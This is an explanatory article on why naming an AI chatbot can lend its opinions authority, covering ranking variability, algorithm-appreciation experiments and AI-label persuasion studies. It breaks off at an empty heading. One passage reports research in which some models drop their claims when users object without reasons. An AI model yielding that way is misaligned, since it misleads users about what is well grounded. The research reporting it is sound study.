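# How attributing an opinion to an AI model gives it authority in public debate

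## What it means to treat a model's opinion as a verdict

When someone quotes an AI model in an argument, or a news outlet reports which city a chatbot ranked first, naming the model may give the answer more weight than the same words would have on their own. Communication researchers have studied similar effects since at least 2001, first with computers that selected news stories and now with large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

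On 16 November 2026, Tom's Guide published *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity to rank the 10 best*, for which Elton Jones asked the four chatbots to list the ten best fast-food chains. Only two of the four lists had the same chain in first place, and Jones put the disagreement in the headline. A writer who had asked a single chatbot could have announced a winner, and readers would not have known that another chatbot ranked a different chain first.

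"Which fast-food chain is best?" is a ranking-style question, which asks a model to order people, places or things, or to name the best or worst, where the order depends on the criteria used. For example, Stacker's *Every major fast-food chain, ranked by real customers* (2026) lists McDonald's last of 23 chains on the American Customer Satisfaction Index. *Restaurant Chains Index 2.0* (2026), by the public relations firm 5WPR, counts how often chatbots named each restaurant chain and lists McDonald's third, with 52 mentions in 288 answers. Both rankings can be right because they measure different things.

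An opinion is a judgment that an informed person can reject without getting a fact wrong. A model's opinion is text that expresses such a judgment, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a belief. Verdict framing means reporting a model's answer as a finding that settles a question, without its conditions or its prompt. A single verb can create this framing. GOBankingRates' *I Asked ChatGPT Which Fast-Food Chain Is Actually Cheapest Now* includes the phrase "ChatGPT concluded", which suggests an inquiry with a result. Readers can at least check prices against menus, but they would have nothing to check if an article about the best chain used the same verb.

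A reader who accepts the answer is deferring only if they accept it because of who or what gave it, rather than because of the reasons given. For example, someone who remembers only that ChatGPT put a burger chain first, and repeats it, is deferring, while someone who reads the chatbot's case for the chain and finds it convincing is not.

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 people, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 midterm elections. Ten percent had used it or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. A voter can learn what a candidate proposes without deferring to the AI. Asking a chatbot whom to vote for is closer to deference, although the voter may still weigh the reasons in the answer.

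### How a model arrives at a ranking

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) therefore describes an answer as a function of the model's fixed weights (the numbers that training produced), the prompt and the sampling procedure.

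Suppose, for illustration, that when a model begins a list of chains, chain A has a 40% probability of coming first, chain B 35% and chain C 25%. Chain A is the most likely to come first, but on average it misses first place in six runs out of ten. A user who asks once sees only one of these results, and the prose is equally fluent whichever chain comes first. Two people who type the same question can also be sending different prompts, because the company behind a chatbot normally puts its own system instructions before the conversation and may add stored details about the user.

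SparkToro, an audience-research company, measured the variation by running 12 requests for brand recommendations a total of 2,961 times. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. This is a strict test, since changing one name breaks the match. How often a brand appeared across many runs was steadier than its rank, but even those counts may not produce a winner. Chick-fil-A led the 5WPR count with 58 of 288 answers, or 20.1%, but six other chains were within the margin of error.

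The task around a question also changes how models rank countries. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as having cooler people or a higher life expectancy, and built rankings of 15 countries from the choices. They set the question inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or asked it on its own. A country's rank differed significantly between at least two of these settings in 89.3% of cases for four subjective traits, including "better vibes", and in 51.3% of cases for democracy and life expectancy, which the researchers treated as objective.

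The order of the options also mattered. The choice stayed the same in only about 80% of trials when the two countries swapped places, and Trhlik and colleagues left the other trials out of their main test. Asking the question with no surrounding task doesn't reveal an underlying ranking either, because all five models then leaned further toward the richer countries of the Global North than they did on average across the settings.

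A model may not have a single ranking of preferences to reveal. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using forced-choice prompts, which allow a model only to name one of the options, without explaining or refusing. One task used dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete, so no single ranking can fit all three preferences.

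Random noise could produce an occasional circle, so Chawla and colleagues compared the models' choices with what one noisy ranking would yield. Suppose every item has a fixed score and chance only blurs the comparisons. If A beats B in 60% of trials and B beats C in 70%, then A must beat C in at least 70%. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, though a single ranking was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. The researchers present the mixture as a description of the models' behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism inside them.

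Some researchers see more stability in models' preferences. Trhlik and colleagues summarise work by Mazeika and colleagues, who collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models and found coherent preferences that grew more coherent with scale. The preferences persisted when the questions were reworded or translated into seven languages, but those checks did not change the task in which the questions were asked. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task in their own version of the experiment, with 50 outcomes, and found that the broad order between categories survived while the finer order inside categories often did not. A model may well have lasting leanings, but a slight preference for one option over close alternatives is much less likely to last, and headlines usually report that kind of preference.

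### Uncertainty and subjectivity

Answers can vary because of uncertainty or subjectivity, and the two call for different treatment. Uncertainty means not knowing an answer that exists. Subjectivity means that the answer depends on values, tastes or chosen criteria, so no single answer is correct. Chawla and colleagues happened to give their models a task of each kind. One was to say which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Physicists have measured this, so a model whose answers vary is uncertain. The other was to say which of two jokes is funnier, which is subjective and can't be settled by measurement.

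A model's answers to questions of fact and questions of taste can look alike. Chawla and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 4.5 orderings to describe the choices of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B about half-lives, but only 1.9 for its choices about jokes, so the model was less settled where a correct answer existed. Gemma 3 12B had a single ordering for jokes, but that consistency does not make its favourite joke the funniest. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times therefore shows how stable its answer is, but not whether the question has a correct answer.

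A model that gives a half-life can usefully add that it is "about 70% sure", but the same phrase would mislead readers about a joke, because it implies that there is a fact to be sure of. Readers need to know what criterion the model used to judge the joke. Most ranking questions involve both facts and value judgments. A list of the best fast-food chains depends partly on prices, which a model can get wrong, and partly on how much price should count against taste, which has no correct answer. Moral questions are harder to classify, because philosophers who believe that some of them have correct answers would treat part of the disagreement over values as uncertainty about those answers.

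### What would justify deference

People sensibly defer to doctors, maps and calculators all the time. Philosophers call a source that merits such deference an epistemic authority. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic authority" to mean a model's "claim to knowledge, competence, or the right to advise". Whether such a claim is justified depends on the source's competence and independence, and on whether anyone is accountable for its judgments.

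Competence is the most familiar ground for authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds the condition that authority is legitimate when people sufficiently understand what the technology does and what it cannot do. A calculator easily meets these conditions, and a chatbot can meet them for some tasks, such as rewording an email. When ranking matters of taste, a chatbot can competently apply a stated criterion or summarize what reviewers tend to praise. Neither skill shows which criterion should count, and that choice often determines who comes first.

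People do defer to others on taste, to restaurant critics for example, and this is often reasonable. A critic's taste holds fairly steady from one review to the next, so a regular reader knows that a certain critic overrates spicy food and can correct for it. If a model's ranking changes with the task and the random sample, its users have much less basis for such a correction.

Agreement between sources counts as evidence only when they did not get the judgment from the same place. Two of Jones's four chatbots ranked the same chain first. But Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences converge across families of models, and models from different companies learn from overlapping bodies of text, so some agreement is to be expected whatever the chain's merits. A source is also less independent when its answer changes to suit the person asking or the company that runs it.

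A critic who signs a review is accountable for it, since readers can question the critic or stop reading them. Bertina and Shakeri, who write about chatbots as personal counsellors, argue that responsibility for a model's advice is spread among designers, providers, regulators and the user, so that no clear person answers for it. The model is a poor substitute for that person, because it may abandon a claim when someone objects without giving a reason. Alnasser and colleagues responded to answers from 14 models with stock objections such as "That's baseless", and the share of replies that abandoned the original claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. A firm reply doesn't prove that the claim has sound grounds either.

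Even a competent source's opinion need not settle a question. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems qualify as authorities through demonstrated reliability and superiority, but objects to preemptionism, the view that their output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange argues that AI systems are opaque and lack the signs that would reveal a failure, and prefers a "total evidence view", on which the user weighs the output with other considerations. This view suits matters of taste well. A diner can use a chatbot's list as some evidence of what people commonly praise without treating the question as settled.

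### Why the name might persuade anyway

People may give a machine's answer extra weight without going through any of this. The best-known explanation is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines are more objective, accurate and impartial than people. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) traces the idea to a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass. Participants rated news stories as higher in quality when they believed a computer rather than a human editor had selected them, although ratings of credibility and liking did not differ. Sundar named the shortcut in 2008, describing it as the inference that if a machine chose something, the choice must be free of ideological bias.

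People differ in how strongly they hold the belief. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people book airline tickets and found that they were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who already believed more strongly that machines are trustworthy disclosed more to the machine, but no more to the human. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a seven-item scale to measure the belief. Their participants attached both positive labels to machines, such as "expert" and "fair", and negative ones, such as "rigid" and "superfluous".

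There are two reasons to doubt that the heuristic carries over to a chatbot's opinions. First, YouGov found in July 2026 that 73% of Americans do not trust AI to make ethical decisions and only 11% do. People who say this to a pollster may still defer to a particular answer, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a general belief that machines are impartial on questions of value. Second, on Sundar's account, a human-like interface should weaken the heuristic because it makes the machine seem less like a machine. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests that human-like language itself encourages users to rely on the text without checking it. If so, chatbots could gain authority in a different way from the computers of 2001.

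The attribution effect is the change in belief or trust caused by saying that a text comes from an AI, when the text itself stays the same. Only a controlled comparison can show whether there is such an effect. Imagine 900 people in three equal groups, who rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that a city should ban cars from its centre. The first group reads nothing and averages 40. The second reads a short argument for the ban under a columnist's name and averages 52. The third reads the same argument under a chatbot's name and averages 55.

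- Persuasive force of the text: 52 − 40 = 12 points
- Attribution effect: 55 − 52 = 3 points

Anyone who compared only the chatbot group with the group that read nothing would attribute a 15-point effect to the AI's name, but 12 of those points come from the argument. The label's effect can also be negative. If the chatbot group had averaged 47, the text would still have persuaded people, but the label would have lowered the average by 5 points. The result also depends on the comparison label. If the argument had averaged 58 under a respected transport economist's name, the chatbot's 55 would be a loss of 3 points relative to that label.

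Waddell ran an experiment of this design with 820 people, who read news stories under a human or an AI byline. The byline made no significant difference on nine of eleven measures, and readers favoured the human byline on the other two, authenticity and trustworthiness. The result gives no support to the idea that an AI label is persuasive in general. It does not settle how readers respond to an opinion attributed to a chatbot, because the experiment used news reports and measured credibility.

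In research on advice, algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, from the University of Georgia, reports that this tendency grows as tasks get harder. Algorithm aversion means giving less weight to advice, or refusing it, because it comes from an algorithm.

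## Experiments on whether people follow advice because an algorithm gave it

Experiments on advice can measure the attribution effect by giving people the same number under different stated sources and recording how far they move their own answers toward it, as well as what they think of it. Most of these experiments used simple formulas rather than chatbots and asked for estimates or forecasts rather than opinions, so their results may not apply to a chatbot's opinions.

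### The same number from two sources

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments on how people use an algorithm's judgment. In most of them, a participant made an estimate, saw a piece of advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured the influence of the advice with this formula:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

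Suppose someone first guesses 200, receives advice of 160 and settles on 180. They have moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is (180 − 200) ÷ (160 − 200) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen stranger, people usually do best by averaging it with their own guess, which gives a weight of 0.5, but in earlier research they typically moved only 30 to 35% of the way.

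In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. One group read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and the other read that an algorithm "ran calculations based on estimates of participants" from a past study. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a very simple algorithm.

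Participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those told it came from people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 200 pounds would change the guess to about 183 if told the advice came from an algorithm, and to about 189 if told it came from people. The difference of nearly six pounds would be due to the word "algorithm".

Logg and colleagues found a similar gap in three other comparisons:

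| What participants estimated | Participants | Human source | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, with new participants | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

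In the last experiment, another 52 people chose which adviser to hear from, and 75% picked the algorithm over the other participant. Older participants in the photograph experiment relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did. People who were more comfortable with numbers relied on it somewhat more. Reliance did not depend on how hard participants found the task, although the University of Georgia research found that algorithm appreciation grows with difficulty.

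Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, the researchers expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to advice labeled as human. Participants had in fact given about 0.1 more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm.

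The human advisers in these experiments were anonymous study participants, which makes them a weak comparison for an algorithm. Some people who received the advice may also have assumed that an algorithm had better data than a few dozen strangers. In a follow-up with 671 people, the researchers therefore stated where the advice came from. One group received the guess of one person, chosen at random from 314, and the other received the output of an algorithm that used all 314 guesses. People gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's output a weight of 0.34.

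Based on averaging, participants should have given the person's single guess a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's pooled estimate a weight close to 1. They therefore undervalued the algorithm's advice by far more than the person's. In these experiments, algorithm appreciation means that people gave good advice more weight when it came from an algorithm, though they did not trust it blindly.

### Where the preference shrank

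The preference weakened when choosing the algorithm meant giving up their own judgment. In another of the experiments, 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before estimating where a US state ranked in departing airline passengers. 88% chose a statistical model over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own.

Participants in both groups were about equally confident in the model. But they were more confident in themselves than in another participant, and Logg and colleagues argue that this overconfidence may partly explain earlier findings of algorithm aversion. If a study only lets people choose between an algorithm and themselves, researchers cannot tell whether they distrust algorithms or are attached to their own opinions.

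Experience reduced the effect further. Logg and colleagues gave four tasks to 301 online participants and 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. One task used the photograph. The others asked for the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both.

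Resisting the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate. They forecast worse than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm, but about equally well when it came from people. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), so the comparison does not prove that expertise caused the resistance.

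### What happens after people see a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

Some participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the true results in 15 practice cases. Others made their own forecasts and saw how they turned out, did both, or had no practice. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

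People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. Across the paper's five studies, human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90 to 97% larger when ranking states by airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it.

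Dietvorst and colleagues then looked only at people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. These people still chose the model less often than those who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to one's own opinion does not fully explain it.

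Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Exaggerated expectations of the model do not fully explain the difference, because people also overestimated themselves. In the largest study, participants without practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but human forecasters got about 2. Participants in several of the studies also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may make human errors easier to forgive.

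The two papers are compatible because Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on the advice. Logg and colleagues also point out that before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent. An algorithm may therefore start with an advantage and lose that advantage when people see it fail.

Readers may never be able to test a ranking of the best cities this way, because no result will show that a chatbot put the wrong city first. They may catch a chatbot in a factual error or notice that two chatbots disagree, as in the fast-food comparison in Tom's Guide. Neither group of researchers tested whether this reduces trust in a model's opinions. If it doesn't, an algorithm could keep its initial advantage for longer on questions of taste than on questions of fact.

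### Predicting what people will like

Logg and colleagues describe song charts and romantic attraction as subjective domains, but the song task involved uncertainty rather than subjectivity. Participants predicted the rank that songs such as Ed Sheeran's "Perfect" would reach on the Billboard Hot 100 that week, and Billboard would soon publish the answer. A song's chart position does not settle the separate question of whether it is good.

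An algorithm has an obvious advantage in predicting a song's chart position, since it can process more sales and streaming data than a person can, but not in deciding whether originality matters more than a catchy chorus. Participants in the dating task also made a prediction. They read about a woman named Julia or a man named Mike and guessed how attractive, funny and enjoyable that person would find a possible date, so their own taste mattered only as a clue to Julia's or Mike's.

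People are less interested in an algorithm's advice when it concerns their own love life. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, most of whom saw Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as equal.

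Castelo and colleagues explain the results by saying that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem to involve measurable facts than with tasks that seem to rely on opinion or intuition. The two teams' dating results don't necessarily conflict, because Logg's participants predicted a third person's reaction and compared an algorithm with 48 strangers, while Castelo's chose an adviser for themselves. Clicks on an advertisement also measure interest in advice, while Logg and colleagues measured how people used advice they had already received.

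An advertisement can make a task seem more objective, and an algorithm more suitable for it, without changing the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Boston University's summary of the research, describes a second advertising experiment in which Castelo and colleagues promoted an algorithm's dating advice in two ways. One advertisement only mentioned the algorithm. The other also said that "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose whom to date, and more people clicked on it.

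Castelo and colleagues measured how much people relied on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance was 0.41 among people told that stock prices are a matter of numerical indicators, and 0.22 among those told that they are a matter of feelings and intuition. When participants had also read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, the gap narrowed to 0.40 versus 0.36. Chatbots can write poems and discuss feelings, so people may be less reluctant to take their advice on matters of taste than they were to take an older algorithm's.

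More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they learned about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This experiment is closer to reading a quoted opinion than a weight-guessing task is, because participants judged written answers, some to questions without a factual solution.

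### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Researchers often put different measures on one scale using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In Logg's photograph experiment, the average weights differed by 0.15 and individual weights had a spread of about 0.36, so d was 0.42. In the two meta-analyses below, a positive d means that people responded better to AI than to humans, and a negative d means the reverse.

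Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalization, meaning treatment that reflects an individual's circumstances. The average effect was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise.

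MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's period. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, where AI can perform as well as people but users want to be treated as individuals.

In the supplement to their paper, Qin and colleagues report that they also tried classifying the tasks by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. No combination that used these ratings significantly predicted a preference for AI. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't due entirely to a belief that machines are logical and humans emotional.

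The framework predicts averages better than individual results. After removing eight outliers, Qin and colleagues estimated that 80% of effects in the favourable category would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, where negative values indicate aversion. Coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the ratings may not match what the original participants thought. Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, and stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use.

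*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person's response to AI would sit at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers' published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows that a new study might find a d anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78.

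Much of the variation depended on who the human was. The average was −0.27 when studies compared AI with a human expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. This helps to explain why Logg's participants favoured the algorithm, since the alternative was usually other study participants. The averages for objective and subjective tasks, −0.19 and −0.26, did not differ statistically significantly, but only 69 of the 440 effects came from subjective tasks, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

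Aversion also weakened over time. The average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onward. In the later period, people tended to judge AI's competence and performance as about equal to a human's (0.02), but they still felt more negatively about AI (−0.17).

These averages are not estimates of the attribution effect, because both teams included many kinds of comparison between AI and humans, such as reactions to robots and to automated decisions, and only some of the original studies kept the content identical. The evidence is also old relative to the technology. The newest articles in Qin's list date from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the newest in Zehnle's date from 2023.

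### What people say and what they do

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether they preferred a human or an algorithm to make ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. A short account of the human's expertise raised the majority by only three percentage points, while a short account of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by eleven, and both accounts together reduced it by eight. Among people with good past experiences of algorithms, the information about data reversed the preference.

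Someone could favour humans in this survey and still move further toward an algorithm's number than toward a person's in Logg's experiments. Kaiser and colleagues asked who should have the power to decide, whereas Logg's participants kept that power and chose how much to use the advice. The risks differed too, since a wrong guess about a stranger's weight harms nobody.

People can also choose an algorithm less often than their stated confidence in it would suggest. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen the model make errors were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human ones, yet most of them bet on the human.

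*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how people acted on advice from general-purpose language models. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their choice. A bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

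Each participant saw one of two recommended portfolios, a riskier one from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models had used the same product information, and participants learned only that the source was an AI system. The researchers placed every final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the riskier one was 1. The two groups would have ended one unit apart if everyone had followed the advice exactly, and in about the same place if everyone had ignored it.

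The two groups' final choices were 0.37 apart, about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. The riskier recommendation put 30% of the money in one very risky fund, and the cautious one put 5% there. If the 37% applied evenly to every product, the groups' average holdings of that fund would differ by about 9 percentage points solely because they saw different recommendations.

Most people followed the advice partway. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the AI's recommendation, on average by about half of the change it suggested. Many stayed attached to their own plans. Some 27% believed that their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of about 3%. Being free to compromise may itself encourage people to use AI advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same three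 researchers who documented algorithm aversion, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

The recommendations had this influence even without reasons. About 32% of the difference passed through to the choices of participants who saw only the numbers, compared with about 41% for those who also read a short rationale, but the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants without a rationale may have judged the recommendation for themselves rather than deferred to it, since everyone could check it against a table of past returns and risks. Choi and colleagues also had no group that received the same portfolio from a human, so their result does not measure the effect of attributing the advice to an algorithm.

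Pension choice resembles a ranking-style question in that the right balance of risk and return depends on the investor. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their expected return for each unit of risk. The recommendations also varied between runs, as chatbots' brand lists do. The researchers used each model's most frequent answer to the same prompt, which appeared in 32 of 100 runs for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 of 100 for GPT-4o. An ordinary user might well have moved toward a different portfolio.

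### What this predicts for rankings

None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot's name changes how people respond to a ranking of cities or public figures, so any prediction about such rankings is an extrapolation. The most likely one is that readers would give a list attributed to ChatGPT more weight than one attributed to an anonymous stranger, but less than one attributed to a critic they respect. People who argue online are often strangers to each other, so quoting a chatbot may give someone authority that their own opinion would lack.

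Presentation should matter too. A ranking with scores to one decimal place looks like the result of a measurement, even if the model chose the criteria and made up the weights. The results from the dating advertisements suggest that such signs of objectivity make people more willing to use an algorithm. Framing the answer as a verdict, with verbs such as "analysed", could have a similar effect. Qin and colleagues' findings on personalization suggest that a reader who asks which city would suit their own family would be harder to persuade.

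People who know a city well already have their own judgment of it, so they will probably change their answers less than people who have never been there. The evidence for this is mixed. The professionals in Logg's research resisted advice, but in the photograph experiment, participants' confidence in their first guess did not predict how much they changed it.

Participants typically moved their estimates part of the way toward the advice, but this may not carry over to public debate. A person can move a private estimate a third of the way toward an algorithm's answer. But someone who shares a chatbot's ranking usually shares the whole list, including the parts they doubt, and readers cannot see how much that person discounted it.

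## Experiments that put an AI label on a political argument

Most of the advice experiments showed people a number labelled with a source. A political argument also gives reasons, so readers may change their minds because of the reasons, the source or both.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 that varied only the stated source of the messages. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message of about 100 words for each of four policy positions, and corrected the factual errors by hand. One message argued that colleges should pay their athletes, citing the $18.9 billion that college sports earned in 2019 and quoting a sports analyst. The others opposed geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), opposed drug importation, and argued that social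 media platforms should be liable for harmful posts.

Each participant rated their agreement with one position from 0 to 100, read the message and rated the position again. One group read that "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had generated the message. A second group read that "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy" had written it, and a third saw no author. Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average, and Gallegos and colleagues found similar results in all three groups:

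| Outcome (0 to 100) | AI label | Human label | No label | AI minus human (95% interval) | AI minus no label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) | 0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) |
| Judged accuracy | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 | −1.19 (−3.50 to 1.13) | −0.35 (−2.67 to 1.96) |
| Willingness to share | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 | −1.66 (−5.49 to 2.18) | −1.65 (−5.49 to 2.19) |

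The last two columns adjust for the topic and, in the first row, for people's initial agreement, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the averages. None of these differences is statistically significant.

Of the people who saw a label, 92% passed a check on whether they believed it, so disbelief in the labels does not explain the result. The check was lenient, because people also passed if they had not wondered about the author before the researchers asked. In the comparison group, which saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so some of them may have suspected an AI while reading.

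### What the null result rules out

Failing to detect a difference does not show that the difference is zero. The 95% confidence intervals in the table show which true differences fit the data reasonably well. For the AI label compared with no label, the interval for agreement runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points. The data therefore rule out a label that cancelled or doubled the message's effect, since either would change agreement by more than 9 points. The label could still have added 1.5 points, about a sixth of the message's effect.

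Gallegos and colleagues designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With the precision they achieved, a true difference of 1 point would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. They acknowledge that effects this small could still matter across a large population, for example in an election.

The interval for the comparison with a human expert runs from a 2.89-point advantage for the human label to a 0.80-point advantage for the AI label. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the AI label carrying more authority than against the human label carrying more.

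When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the 86 people who had failed the check, the AI-label group scored 1.82 points lower than the human-label group, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10. This estimate is harder to interpret because they removed 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. If people who doubt a label are also harder to persuade, removing more of them from the human-label group would raise its average relative to the AI-label group's.

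In the older half of the sample, the AI label did worse than the human label by 3.13 points, a statistically significant difference. But a direct test of whether age changed the label's effect fell just short of significance.

The choice of topics also limits how widely the result applies. Gallegos and colleagues picked issues on which few people had firm views, because a label can't change the effect of a message that persuades nobody. On abortion or gun control, readers may think harder about whose side an author is on, and might then see an AI as more neutral than a human, or more suspect.

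Both labels also included the word "expert". If "AI" lowered people's trust and "expert" raised it, the two effects could cancel out and give the AI group the same result as the group that saw no label. The experiment can't distinguish this from a label that had no effect. People who quote a chatbot in an argument usually name a product and don't call it an expert. The messages also cited statistics and named authorities, so the label may have added little.

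*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI label named a product. Participants who held false or unsupported political beliefs had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers presented as ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Participants became less certain of their beliefs, and 29% switched to a more accurate position. Believing that they were talking with a human expert increased the change, but believing that they were talking with ChatGPT did not.

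Other research on conversations also suggests that AI can persuade people without being labeled as AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that talking with a model weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people perceived the AI as human. Ballot and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 554 people for *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further when participants thought they were talking with a human, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*.

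*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments comparing AI and human persuaders, with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found no difference in how much AI and humans influenced perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people intended to do.

### Where an AI label lowers credibility

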